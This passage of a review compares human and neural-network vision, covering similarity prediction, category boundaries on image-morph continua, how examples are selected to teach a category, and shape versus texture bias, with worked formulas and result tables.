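Separation is high when photographs of the same kind of object lie much closer together than photographs in general. Intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, which can be far fewer than the number of values in each embedding. The negative correlation came mainly from the CLIP models.

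The result for size contradicts Muttenthaler and colleagues, who found that larger networks did not generally match similarity judgments better. Demircan and colleagues suspect that their own tasks are more demanding. But size, data and objective are also correlated in public models. The CLIP models learned from 400 million to 2 billion images, so a correlation across all the vision models can't separate the effect of captions from that of data.

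For a better-controlled test, the researchers used networks that an earlier project had trained on the same 15 million captioned images with CLIP, SimCLR, or both objectives together. At every model size, CLIP predicted human judgments better than SimCLR, and the combination did best, so data quantity does not fully explain CLIP's success. However, captions add information that the images lack, and the comparison does not show whether CLIP's advantage comes from contrasting images with text or just from that extra information.

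The same networks cast doubt on some of the other correlations. Compared with CLIP, SimCLR's embeddings separated kinds of object better, more closely resembled the features that defined the task, and had a lower intrinsic dimensionality. Based on the correlations in the table, SimCLR should have predicted people better, but it did worse. These properties may therefore correlate with good predictions across public models without causing them.

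The 86 models included convolutional networks and transformers, but they also differed in size, training data and objective, so the study did not isolate the effect of architecture. Demircan and colleagues note that training every combination would have required too much computing. Only one supervised transformer did better than the human-derived features. Its result shows that a transformer can do well without training on captions, but one large network is not evidence that transformers do well in general.

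#### Other measures of agreement gave different rankings

Demircan and colleagues tested whether a network that matches people in one task also matches them in others, as it should if human alignment were a single property of a network. They correlated their own scores with those from four other sources of human data.

| Human data | Correlation with the learning tasks |
|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices on THINGS, fitted map | 0.61 |
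| Odd-one-out choices on THINGS, unmodified embeddings | 0.54 |
| Peterson and colleagues' similarity ratings (animals, fruits and vegetables) | 0.35 |
| Fine-grained choices between two images | No correlation found |
| ClickMe maps of the image regions that people find important | −0.48 |

The two highest correlations were unsurprising, because the learning tasks used THINGS photographs and took their correct answers from odd-one-out judgments. Both were still only moderate. The correlation fell to 0.35 with independent similarity ratings.

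The negative correlation with ClickMe means that networks relying on the same parts of an image as people tended to be worse at predicting how people learned. Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people pixel by pixel may conflict with matching how they relate whole objects. However, they could compute the ClickMe score only for supervised classifiers, which excludes CLIP, the best predictor of learning, so the correlation need not hold for vision models in general.

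## Category boundaries along morph continua

Most photographs of everyday objects are too easy to classify to show where one category ends and another begins. Researchers sometimes choose objects on which people agree. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), for example, used 12 kinds of object that had each reached at least 90 percent agreement when people in a pilot study named them freely. Two networks can label all such images correctly and still disagree about an animal halfway between a duck and a rabbit.

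A morph continuum provides intermediate cases. In *Newly learned categories induce pre-attentive categorical perception of faces*, thirty students saw nine blends of two faces, in steps of 10 percent, and said which face each blend resembled more. Their answers switched near the midpoint. A psychometric curve fitted to such answers shows where the boundary lies and how sharp it is.

### Three ways to make a continuum

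One method is to draw the images with computer graphics and change the parameters step by step. *RUBubbles as a novel tool to study categorization learning* describes artificial stimuli of this kind. The experimenter knows exactly what changes between two images and can make the physical steps equal. But Liao, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Material recognition from cross-category morphing*, object that varying one property at a time removes the correlations between properties found in real things.

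Liao and colleagues instead used StyleGAN, a generative network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. They trained one version on photographs of soap and then adapted copies of it to rocks and squishy toys. To blend a soap with a rock, they moved the latent code w in a straight line from one to the other:

w(λ) = w(soap) + λ (w(rock) − w(soap))

They moved the generator's own weights in the same way, so λ = 0.5 gives an image from a half-soap, half-rock network.

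A third method uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding of a text prompt. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, blended the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" with a mixing level α:

e(α) = (1 − α) e(duck) + α e(rabbit)

This method needs two prompts and no new training, so researchers can apply it to almost any pair of categories.

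### Equal steps for a generator and for people

Equal steps in λ or α need not produce equal visible changes. In *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that with evenly spaced text embeddings, the image might barely change over a long stretch and then change a great deal within a short one. They therefore spaced the mixing levels unevenly to make the visible changes more even. Blending text embeddings worked well for related prompts, such as a dog and a cat, but often failed for less related ones.

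The midpoint also depends on the path between the prompts. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator that Hu and colleagues used, a prompt's embedding consists of 77 vectors, and their order makes no difference to the image. The usual method still blends them by position, the first vector of one prompt with the first of the other, and so on. In *Which Way from B to A*, Karris, Flores and colleagues (2025) instead paired the vectors to minimize the total squared distance between partners. In tests on 10,000 pairs of captions, this pairing gave significantly smoother image series when the captions were moderately to very similar. Where it helped most, the usual method had often produced intermediate images that looked unlike either end.

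Researchers can correct for uneven steps by measuring how people see the images. Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2025) did this for 108 scenes, such as a fish on a coral reef, in *Synthesis and perceptual scaling of high-resolution naturalistic images using Stable Diffusion*. They kept the prompt fixed and blended the random noise that the diffusion model starts from, so a series ran from one fish to another without leaving the category. From 200 blends per scene, they selected ten images spaced roughly evenly by LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed from a network's activations. Some series still had sudden jumps, even with 1,000 blends.

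Next, 1,113 people judged which of two images was more similar to a third. The order derived from these judgments had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the LPIPS order, so LPIPS was useful for a first selection but did not replace the human data. The spacing also predicted memory errors, as people confused an image with a neighbour more often than with a distant one. Calibrating with LPIPS alone would make comparisons between networks and people partly circular, because one network's distances would determine the spacing of the images used to test other networks' distances.

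### Ducks and rabbits

Hu and colleagues made 300 images of duck–rabbit hybrids, using five mixing levels (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7), six guidance scales and ten random starting points for each combination. The guidance scale controls how strongly the text embedding steers the image. Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit".

The researchers gave the same images to eight ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet has no single class for ducks or for rabbits, so they averaged each network's probabilities over two duck classes and three rabbit classes, then computed

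p(rabbit) = average rabbit probability / (average rabbit probability + average duck probability)

From these probabilities they drew random answers for 19 simulated participants per network and fitted the same curve as for people. They defined bias as the mixing level at which both answers are equally likely, minus 0.5, and sensitivity as the slope of the curve at that level. A negative bias means an image can be less than half rabbit and still count as a rabbit. To check that the results did not depend on one pair of animals, they repeated the experiment on 20 other people with elephants and rabbits.

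The table averages their estimates over the six guidance scales, for people and seven of the networks.

| Observer | Type | Bias, duck–rabbit | Slope, duck–rabbit | Bias, elephant–rabbit | Slope, elephant–rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | −0.02 | 6.0 | 0.00 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | −0.06 | 7.6 | −0.04 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | −0.07 | 7.7 | −0.01 | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | −0.07 | 7.8 | −0.03 | 7.4 |
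| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | −0.08 | 7.7 | −0.02 | 6.5 |
| MobileNetV3-L | Convolutional | −0.09 | 7.6 | −0.02 | 7.2 |
| CORnet-S | Convolutional | −0.09 | 6.9 | −0.03 | 6.7 |
| AlexNet | Convolutional | −0.07 | 5.2 | 0.02 | 5.8 |

With ducks and rabbits, all eight classifiers had a stronger bias towards rabbits than people did. At a mixing level of 0.45, the fitted curves predict that a ResNet-50 will usually answer "rabbit" and people will answer "duck" slightly more often than "rabbit". With elephants and rabbits, seven of the eight leaned further towards rabbits than people did, though usually by less than with ducks. AlexNet leaned slightly towards elephants. The midpoint of the continuum is a property of the generator, not a correct answer, but the gap between people and networks doesn't depend on it.

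Hu and colleagues also generated 120 images from the unmixed duck and rabbit prompts. Seven networks classified all of them correctly, and AlexNet made one mistake. A test using only such clear images would not have revealed the difference in boundaries.

The source of the bias is uncertain. Hu and colleagues suggest the networks' training or the statistics of the generated images. The scoring may also contribute. For example, ImageNet has a separate class for geese, so any probability a network assigns to that class when shown a hybrid counts toward neither of the two categories being compared. The bias also varied with the generator's settings. As the guidance scale rose from 2.5 to 15, AlexNet's bias shrank from −0.14 to −0.04.

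Most networks also switched more sharply than people did, although AlexNet was less sharp at high guidance scales. This difference is harder to interpret because people's curves flatten when they tire or press the wrong key, while a network's slope depends on how confident its probabilities are. Rescaling those probabilities would change the slope but leave the network's preferred answers almost the same. Many of the reported slopes also lie outside their 95 percent confidence intervals. For people at a guidance scale of 5, for example, the estimate is 6.20 but the interval is 4.39 to 5.89.

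Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers and convolutional networks have similar boundaries. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 had almost the same average slope in each experiment. ViT-B/16 had the smallest bias of the eight networks for ducks and rabbits but the largest for elephants and rabbits, where ResNet-50 had the smallest. All eight learned from ImageNet labels, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but only one was a transformer.

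#### Outputs and distances

This experiment compared people's judgments with the classifiers' outputs and, as Hu and colleagues point out, did not measure distances between embeddings. A classifier's boundary depends on the learned weights in its last layer as well as on the embeddings, so two networks could arrange the 300 images differently and still have the same boundary. The similar boundaries are therefore not evidence that transformer and convolutional embeddings are equally human-like.

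*Scaling models of visual working memory to natural images* (Bates, Alvarez and Gershman, 2024) used distances to predict memory errors rather than categories. The data came from 20 people who had seen an indoor scene and then tried to find it again on a wheel of 360 gradually changing scenes. The model computed the cosine similarity between a network's features for the original scene and for each of the 360 options, added random noise to each similarity and chose the option with the highest result. Its only fitted parameter was the strength of memory.

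The rank correlation between the model's average errors and people's was 0.85 for a CLIP ResNet-50, 0.84 for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.83 for VGG-19, so the transformer again had no advantage in this comparison of distances. Raw pixels reached 0.70, partly because some wheels contained much more varied scenes than others and were easier for almost any model. Each network's score comes from its best-fitting layer, which can make the score slightly too high.

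### Soap, rocks and squishy toys

Liao and colleagues measured perceived similarity and category choices on the same morphs. Their 130 images formed ten continua, each running from a soap to a rock to a squishy toy in 13 levels.

In the first experiment, 20 people saw three images at a time from one half of a continuum and chose the more similar pair. Difference scaling was then used to estimate the positions on a line that best explained their choices. A straight line relating these perceived positions to morph level explained 97 percent of their variance on average, so for these images, people perceived equal steps in the generator as nearly equal.

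Another 27 people chose the material of each image from ten options. "Crystal/rock" answers rose sharply between the images with 33 and 50 percent rock, and fell sharply between 50 and 33 percent on the other side of the continuum. People were less confident at the midpoints than at the ends. They could therefore see the images change steadily and still switch categories abruptly.

Many intermediate images seemed to belong to a third category. People described mixtures of one third rock and two thirds toy as wax, play dough, jelly or plastic. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) explains that difference scaling assumes perception varies along one dimension and always in the same direction, so the method can't detect a third category. A two-way choice can't detect one either. Hu and colleagues' participants had to choose duck or rabbit even if a hybrid looked like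 neither. Even unmixed soaps and toys were ambiguous when people had ten options, with median agreement of 61 percent for soaps and 44 percent for toys, compared with 93 percent for rocks.

The 27 people also rated five properties of each material. Differences in rated rigidity correlated with differences in category choices at 0.67, compared with 0.27 for smoothness, 0.11 for glossiness and 0.06 for translucency. People seem to have separated rocks from soaps and toys mainly by how rigid the objects looked.

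Liao and colleagues trained a small ResNet with the contrastive method SimCLR to test whether visual similarity alone could produce this arrangement. Its embeddings separated real photographs of soaps, rocks and toys into clusters, but grouped the 130 morphs mostly by continuum, so a soap lay near the rock it turned into. The space built from people's property ratings instead separated rocks from the rest. A SimCLR network trained on ImageNet also failed to reproduce the human clusters, so the narrow training set was probably not the main reason for the mismatch.

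Liao and colleagues conclude that learning visual similarity is not enough to reproduce how people represent materials, but their evidence is only suggestive. They compared the human and network spaces by eye on flat maps made with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, and they do not report a correlation between the two spaces. Their human space also came from ratings of properties such as rigidity, not from the similarity judgments, so the SimCLR embeddings could match those judgments well and still differ from the property ratings. Both networks were convolutional, so the study provides no evidence about transformers.

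### From distances to categories

If people can see steady change and still switch categories abruptly, a model needs to account for both. *Perceptual distances, not categories, encoded along the human ventral visual pathway*, a talk abstract by Wilson (2026), reports that networks trained on ImageNet account for them at different stages. Wilson used a diffusion model to blend objects and collected perceived distances and category choices. The networks' late layers matched the perceived distances, and the sharp categories appeared only when the final layer computed class scores and turned them into probabilities. Activity in people's visual cortex also matched perceived distances better than category choices. The abstract does not name the networks and gives no figures, so the strength of the effect is unknown.

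Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose an embedding moves in a straight line and in equal steps from a duck at step 0 to a rabbit at step 10. A linear readout then changes by the same amount at each step. If the rabbit score minus the duck score is s − 5 at step s, the probability of "rabbit" is

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − 5)))

The first step raises this probability by about 1 percentage point, from 0.7 to 1.8 percent. The step from 5 to 6 raises it by 23 points, from 50 to 73 percent. The embedding moves the same distance in both steps, so the larger increase comes entirely from the readout.

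Other work suggests that categories also affect earlier layers. *Categorical Perception* (2020) examined trained classifiers on morph continua and found that neighbouring images were further apart in their layers near a category boundary than within a category. The effect was stronger in deeper layers. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, give a theoretical reason. Noise in a network's activity does most harm near a boundary, where a small error can change the answer, so a network that learns categories efficiently should spread images out there. More precisely, the sensitivity of its activity to small changes in the image should follow the sensitivity of the category probabilities. On a two-category continuum with a logistic curve of slope k, the latter is

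F(s) = k² P(s) (1 − P(s))

which is largest where P is 0.5. If the two matched exactly, a small step at the boundary would move the embedding about 3.6 times as far as the same step where the network is 98 percent certain. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found a good match in networks trained on artificial data and handwritten digits.

These results conflict with Wilson's abstract only if the stretching is strong. A layer could spread images out somewhat near a boundary and still follow perceived distance much more closely than it follows people's all-or-nothing choices. Researchers could test this by measuring the distances between successive images in the late layers of the same networks and comparing them with the differences people perceive between those images.

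In either case, an embedding that fits similarity judgments well cannot predict category choices without a decision rule that sets where the boundary lies and how sharp it is. Fitting that rule to people's answers separately for each network can hide real differences between embeddings. A better test is to fit the rule on one continuum and use it to predict another. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a simple correction would fail this test. Shifting the ResNet-50's boundary by about 0.06 would match people's on ducks and rabbits, but on elephants and rabbits the gap was only about 0.01, so the same shift would move the network's boundary further from people's.

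## Choosing examples to teach a category

Distances between image embeddings can help predict whether someone teaching a category will show typical members or extreme ones, because a computer can use them to find the most central set of images or the most varied one. Qiu and colleagues compared such predictions with the choices of 24 adults. The transformer did better than the convolutional networks in most comparisons but not all, and much of its lead came from trials in which people chose a single picture. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's statement that transformer embeddings "consistently aligned more closely with human behavior."

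### How people choose examples

For *Teaching by Examples* in the 1990s, Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues had people learn a category and then teach it to someone else. Across four experiments with 412 participants, people agreed closely on which examples to show and in what order. They typically began with several ideal members, then showed a clear non-member, and ended with borderline cases.

Khan, Mutlu and Zhu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked people to teach a robot where a threshold lay along a single dimension. Two theories of teaching imply opposite choices of examples. Under one, the teacher gives the smallest set of examples that identifies the threshold, which is one just on each side of it. Under the other, curriculum learning, the teacher starts with easy cases far from the threshold. People differed in how they taught, using three distinct strategies, one of which fitted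 curriculum learning.

Both tasks involved a boundary between members and non-members. When a teacher can show only members, the examples have to convey both the centre of the category and its extent. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, proposed that teachers choose examples according to what a learner would conclude from them:

P(teacher shows d | category h) ∝ P(learner infers h | examples d)^α

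The exponent α controls how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples, and the researchers set it to 1. The learner assumes the teacher chooses this way. For example, if a teacher marks two points to show where a rectangle is, a learner who expects help will infer the smallest rectangle that contains both, so the teacher does best to mark opposite corners. When 18 students taught rectangles, corners accounted for 87 percent of their positive examples after adjustment for area.

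Shafto and colleagues also tested a graded category much like a morph continuum. They gave 28 students 27 cards, each showing a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, with most lengths close to the average of 14.5. The students picked three cards to teach someone the distribution of lengths. Nearly half picked one of the six shortest lines, one of the six longest and one of the fifteen in between. Drawing three cards at random would produce such a set only 18 percent of the time.

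Another 84 people saw three of these lines and rated whether lines of other lengths belonged to the category. They accepted a narrower range of lengths when they believed that a teacher had picked the examples than when they believed the examples were random. Extreme examples might otherwise make a category seem broader than it is, but if learners assume that a teacher has marked its limits, they have less reason to accept lengths outside them.

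Still, what a learner would infer from examples does not fully explain how people choose them. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, people taught short patterns by making necklaces that contained them. Their necklaces were simpler than those predicted by a model based on what a learner would infer, and adding a penalty for complexity to the model did not fully explain the difference.

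Computer scientists who select images to teach people also have to choose between typical and unusual examples. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018) found that an existing algorithm tended to pick outliers, because it selected images only by how much they would reduce a learner's expected errors. The researchers added a term based on each image's average squared distance from the rest of its class, so that the algorithm would also favour representative images.

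### Four selection rules

Qiu and colleagues used three categories of invented creatures, each a morph continuum. Mélanie Havy and Sandra Waxman designed creatures of this kind for research with infants, and LaTourrette and Waxman (2022) describe them in *Sparse labels, no problems*. Each continuum blends two colourful animals, so colour, shape and body proportions all change together. Adults have no prior knowledge of such categories and have to judge from the pictures which would be good examples.

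The 24 participants chose one, two or three examples to teach a learner. To get the models' choices, Qiu and colleagues computed similarities from the embeddings of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, then found the set of images that scored highest under each of four selection rules. Each prediction therefore tests an embedding and a rule together.

If s(i,j) is the similarity between images i and j, and the category contains n images, the rules work as follows:

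- Prototypicality picks the images with the highest average similarity to the whole category. If similarity is cosine similarity, and every embedding has length one, these are the images closest to the category's average.
- Joint representativeness picks the set in which every image in the category has a similar image. The score of a set S is R(S) = (1/n) Σ max s(i,j), where the maximum is over the chosen images j and the sum is over all images i.
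- Diversity picks images that are dissimilar from one another. For two images, the score is 1 − s(j,k).
- The combined rule adds representativeness and diversity.

A small example shows how these rules differ. Six images lie at positions 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on a continuum, and the similarity of two images is 1 minus the squared distance between them. The table gives the scores of three possible pairs. A pair's prototypicality is the average of its two images' prototypicality.

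| Pair | Prototypicality | Representativeness | Diversity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.93 |

Prototypicality selects 0.4 and 0.6, the two most central images. They are almost redundant, because both represent the middle and leave out the ends. Representativeness selects 0.2 and 0.8, so every image is within one step of a chosen one. Diversity selects 0 and 1.

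The combined rule also selects 0 and 1 here, because moving the pair from 0.2 and 0.8 to the ends gains 0.64 in diversity and loses only 0.04 in representativeness. The balance can be different with real embeddings. When choosing two images, the combined rule and the diversity rule had different errors in both of Qiu and colleagues' networks, so the rules must have chosen different pairs for at least some of the creatures.

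When the teacher can show only one image, three of the rules choose the same one. The image with the highest average similarity to the category is both the most representative and the most prototypical. Diversity needs at least two images, so it adds nothing to the combined rule.

### What people chose

When participants chose two or three examples, they often included the extreme ends of the continuum. The representativeness rule rarely selected the ends, instead selecting images a little further in, as in the worked example. The combined rule better predicted participants' use of the ends. When participants chose only one example, they differed more from one another.

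Qiu and colleagues scored each set of examples for prototypicality, which is how central the images are, and diversity, which is how spread out they are. A model's error is the absolute difference between its score and the human score. Some errors are as small as 0.007, which suggests that the researchers averaged people's scores before comparing them with the model's. If they had compared the model with each person separately, differences between people would have made such a small error very unlikely.

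The table shows the errors for each number of examples. With one example there is no diversity score.

| Examples | Rule | Prototypicality error, ResNet | Prototypicality error, ViT | Diversity error, ResNet | Diversity error, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diversity | 0.199 | 0.199 | – | – |
| 1 | The other three rules | 0.181 | 0.109 | – | – |
| 2 | Prototypicality | 0.321 | 0.312 | 0.557 | 0.538 |
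| 2 | Representativeness | 0.090 | 0.107 | 0.094 | 0.127 |
| 2 | Diversity | 0.135 | 0.115 | 0.356 | 0.245 |
| 2 | Combined | 0.097 | 0.070 | 0.189 | 0.055 |
| 3 | Prototypicality | 0.308 | 0.284 | 0.805 | 0.750 |
| 3 | Representativeness | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| 3 | Diversity | 0.083 | 0.015 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| 3 | Combined | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.087 | 0.062 |

The selection rule affected the error much more than the choice of network did. For two examples, replacing prototypicality with representativeness lowered the average of the two errors from 0.439 to 0.092 for the ResNet and from 0.425 to 0.117 for the ViT. The largest difference between the networks under any one rule was 0.080. People evidently did not just pick the most typical images, and this conclusion holds with similarities from either network.

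It is less clear which of the other rules describes people best. For two examples, representativeness had the lowest average error with the ResNet, and the combined rule had the lowest with the ViT. For three examples, the ViT's average errors under representativeness, diversity and the combined rule were 0.033, 0.039 and 0.040, too close to favour any of them.

With three examples, the diversity rule and the combined rule also had identical diversity errors in each network, although their prototypicality errors differed. This would happen if the diversity score used distances along the continuum. For three images at positions a, b and c, in that order, the pairwise distances add up to 2(c − a), so the score would depend only on the two outer images. A teacher who put the remaining image halfway between them would get the same score as one who put it next to an end.

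### Does the transformer match people better?

Averaged over the number of examples, the ViT had lower errors than the ResNet, but the size of the difference varied widely. Under the combined rule, the prototypicality error was 0.066 for the ViT and 0.095 for the ResNet. Under representativeness, the diversity errors were nearly equal, at 0.071 for the ViT and 0.072 for the ResNet.

The ViT had the lower error in 16 of the 20 comparisons in the detailed table, the ResNet had the lower error in three, and they tied in one. This count treats the four rules separately even when only one example is selected. Three of the rules then choose the same image, so three of the ViT's 16 wins are a single result. The ResNet did better on both scores when representativeness selected two examples, and on prototypicality when the combined rule selected three.

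#### Where the lead comes from

The published prototypicality errors are simple averages over one, two and three examples. Under representativeness, this calculation gives 0.087 for the ViT and 0.108 for the ResNet, which resolves the paper's inconsistency about which figure belongs to which network. The calculation also shows how much each condition contributes to the difference.

Under the combined rule, the ViT leads by 0.029, and 0.024 of that comes from the trials with one example. Under representativeness, those trials account for the entire lead. Without them, the ResNet's average prototypicality error is about 0.072 and the ViT's about 0.077.

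The single-example condition tests only which image each network places at the centre of a category, not how people balance typical examples against varied ones. People also differed most in this condition. With only three categories, one different choice could produce much of the 0.072 difference between the networks' errors. If images are 0.2 apart and the score is the distance from the middle, moving the choice from 0.6 to 0.8 in one category changes the average score by 0.067.

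The networks nearly tie on diversity under representativeness because two larger differences almost cancel out. The ResNet's error was 0.033 lower with two examples, and the ViT's was 0.037 lower with three. Simple averages of these errors are 0.0735 for the ViT and 0.0755 for the ResNet. These are slightly higher than the published figures, but the networks are almost equal either way.

#### Average choices and popular choices

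The ViT's largest advantage over the ResNet was in diversity when the combined rule selected two examples, with an error of 0.055 against 0.189. This result does not depend on the one-example trials, so it is better evidence for the transformer than the overall averages.

But the ranking appears to reverse when we use the most popular human choice instead of the average score. In Qiu and colleagues' table of these choices, the ResNet's combined rule seems to match the most popular choice for one, two and three examples, while the ViT's does not. Both results can be true because the most popular choice can be far from the average.

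Suppose 10 of 24 people choose the images at 0 and 1, and the other 14 are divided among the pairs 0 and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.4 and 1. The most popular pair has a distance of 1, but the average distance is 0.77. A model that chooses 0 and 1 matches the most people possible, yet its diversity error is 0.23. A model that chooses 0.2 and 1 has an error of only 0.03, although nobody chose that pair.

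Neither measure uses all the information in people's choices. With the average, a model can score well for a set that no one would pick, and the most popular choice leaves out everyone who chose differently. Inbar and Golan avoided both problems in their typicality study by turning each model's scores into probabilities for every possible answer. The same method would work here, since each rule gives every set of images a score. A network would then do well if it gave high probabilities to the sets that the 24 people chose.

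#### Scaling the scores

Qiu and colleagues also average the prototypicality and diversity errors into one overall measure, so the scale of each score matters. An image at 0.2 lies 0.3 from the middle of the continuum. Dividing this distance by the length of the continuum leaves it at 0.3, but dividing by the largest possible distance from the middle, 0.5, makes it 0.6. The second method doubles every prototypicality error, which gives that error more weight in the overall measure but cannot change which network has the lower prototypicality error.

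For three examples under the combined rule, the overall error was 0.047 for the ResNet and 0.040 for the ViT. The paper is inconsistent about how it normalises the prototypicality score, and doubling the prototypicality errors would shrink the ViT's advantage from 0.007 to between 0.001 and 0.002. Differences as small as 0.007 are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

#### Three categories and two networks

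Qiu and colleagues checked the range of variation in their creatures using similarities from the ResNet, one of the two networks being compared. If this had any effect, it probably helped the ResNet, because its embeddings were already known to reflect the variation, so it is unlikely to explain why the ViT did better. A check based on people's similarity judgments would have favoured neither network.

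The choice of creatures could matter more. LaTourrette and Waxman showed each of 24 two-year-olds six creatures spaced evenly along one of two continua, along with some unrelated objects. They then showed each child the midpoint of that continuum next to a creature from a new category. Children who had learned the category should look longer at the new creature. The children looked at it 66 percent of the time after seeing one continuum but 52 percent, close to no preference, after the other. Earlier studies with the same images had found no such difference. Even carefully matched continua can therefore give different results, and an average over three of them may change when researchers add a fourth.

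Qiu and colleagues suggest that attention across the whole image may produce similarities closer to those people use when they choose examples. But they tested only one network of each kind, and they recommend comparing a broader range of architectures. The abstract on eScholarship, the University of California's publication site, includes their conclusions about the selection rules but leaves out the sentence about transformers.

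## Shape, texture and images built to separate models

Qiu and colleagues suggest that transformers may match people better because attention covers the whole image. This is similar to the most common explanation of a transformer advantage, which is that people categorise objects by overall shape, convolutional networks rely on local texture such as fur or scales, and attention combines distant parts into a shape. Later experiments cast doubt on the claim about texture and suggest that transformers become good at recognising overall shape only with suitable training.

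### Cue-conflict images

Robert Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images to find out whether shape or texture matters more. Each image shows the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one photograph with the surface patterns of another. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), they combined 160 photographs for shape with 48 for texture to make 1,280 images from 16 everyday categories.

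The usual score is shape bias:

shape bias = n(shape) / (n(shape) + n(texture))

Here n(shape) and n(texture) are the numbers of images that a network labels by shape and by texture. The score ignores all other answers. If a network labels 300 images by shape, 500 by texture and the remaining 480 by neither, its shape bias is 37.5 percent, although it recognised the shape in only 23 percent of the images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) puts people's shape bias at about 95 percent, while a standard ResNet-50 typically follows the texture 70 to 80 percent of the time.

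Two observers can have the same shape bias and still make mistakes on different images. Error consistency measures whether they are right and wrong on the same ones. Suppose a person labels 90 percent of images correctly and a network labels 80 percent correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 72 percent of the images and both wrong on 2 percent, so their expected agreement is 74 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their error consistency, a statistic also known as Cohen's kappa, is

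κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23

A value of 0 means they agree no more often than they would if their errors were unrelated, and 1 means they get exactly the same images right and wrong.

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) uses both scores to compare four vision transformers with a ResNet-50. All five models were pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K collection and on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, so training data doesn't confound the comparison of architectures. Model size might, because even a Base-size transformer has more than three times as many parameters as a ResNet-50. The transformers had higher shape bias and higher error consistency with people than the ResNet-50 did.

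Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer a network gives, although mistaking a car for a truck is probably a more human error than mistaking it for a dog. Tuli and colleagues also counted how often each of the 16 categories was mistaken for each of the others, which gives 240 kinds of error, and measured how far each network's distribution of errors was from people's. By this measure, the ResNet was closer to people than the transformers were. When they counted only which categories a network got wrong, not what it mistook them for, the transformers were closer.

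Neither measure is clearly more trustworthy. The networks in the study with more human-like results on the coarser measure also tended to label more images by shape, so that measure may partly repeat the shape-bias result. The finer measure is probably noisy, because it spreads the errors on 1,280 images over 240 cells, or about five images per cell at most. The paper's abstract describes transformers' errors as more consistent with people's, which is true on two of the paper's three measures.

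In a further experiment, Tuli and colleagues found that a network can rely more on shape without making more human-like mistakes. They continued training the ResNet and the smallest transformer on ImageNet photographs that they had rotated, blurred, recoloured or partly covered. Shape bias rose in both networks, but the ResNet's error consistency with people fell and the transformer's did not change reliably.

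Small differences in error consistency are also hard to establish. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated the scores from a well-known comparison of many models with people. A CLIP-trained transformer came first, but each model's confidence interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than the models were with them. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* describes an earlier analysis of 52 models in which those trained on the most data made the most human-like errors, so some of the differences between architectures may be due to differences in training data.

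### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in the original cue-conflict experiment. The "texture" of a chair still contains the chair's colours and parts of its outline. The texture also fills the background, so the image contains more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on icons of each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

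Doshi and colleagues tested the effect of the background by removing the texture outside the object. Shape bias rose substantially across a wide range of networks, even though the networks and shapes were unchanged. The increase was about as large as that from training a network on stylised images to make it rely on shape. Part of the texture bias in the original results therefore comes from how the images were made.

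Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, instead of setting two against each other, and measured how much recognition declined. They chose 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as a beak or a wheel. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of category names instead of icons.

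The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Type | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | Convolutional | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | Convolutional | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
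| ConvNeXtV2 | Convolutional | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | Transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | Transformer | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | Transformer | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
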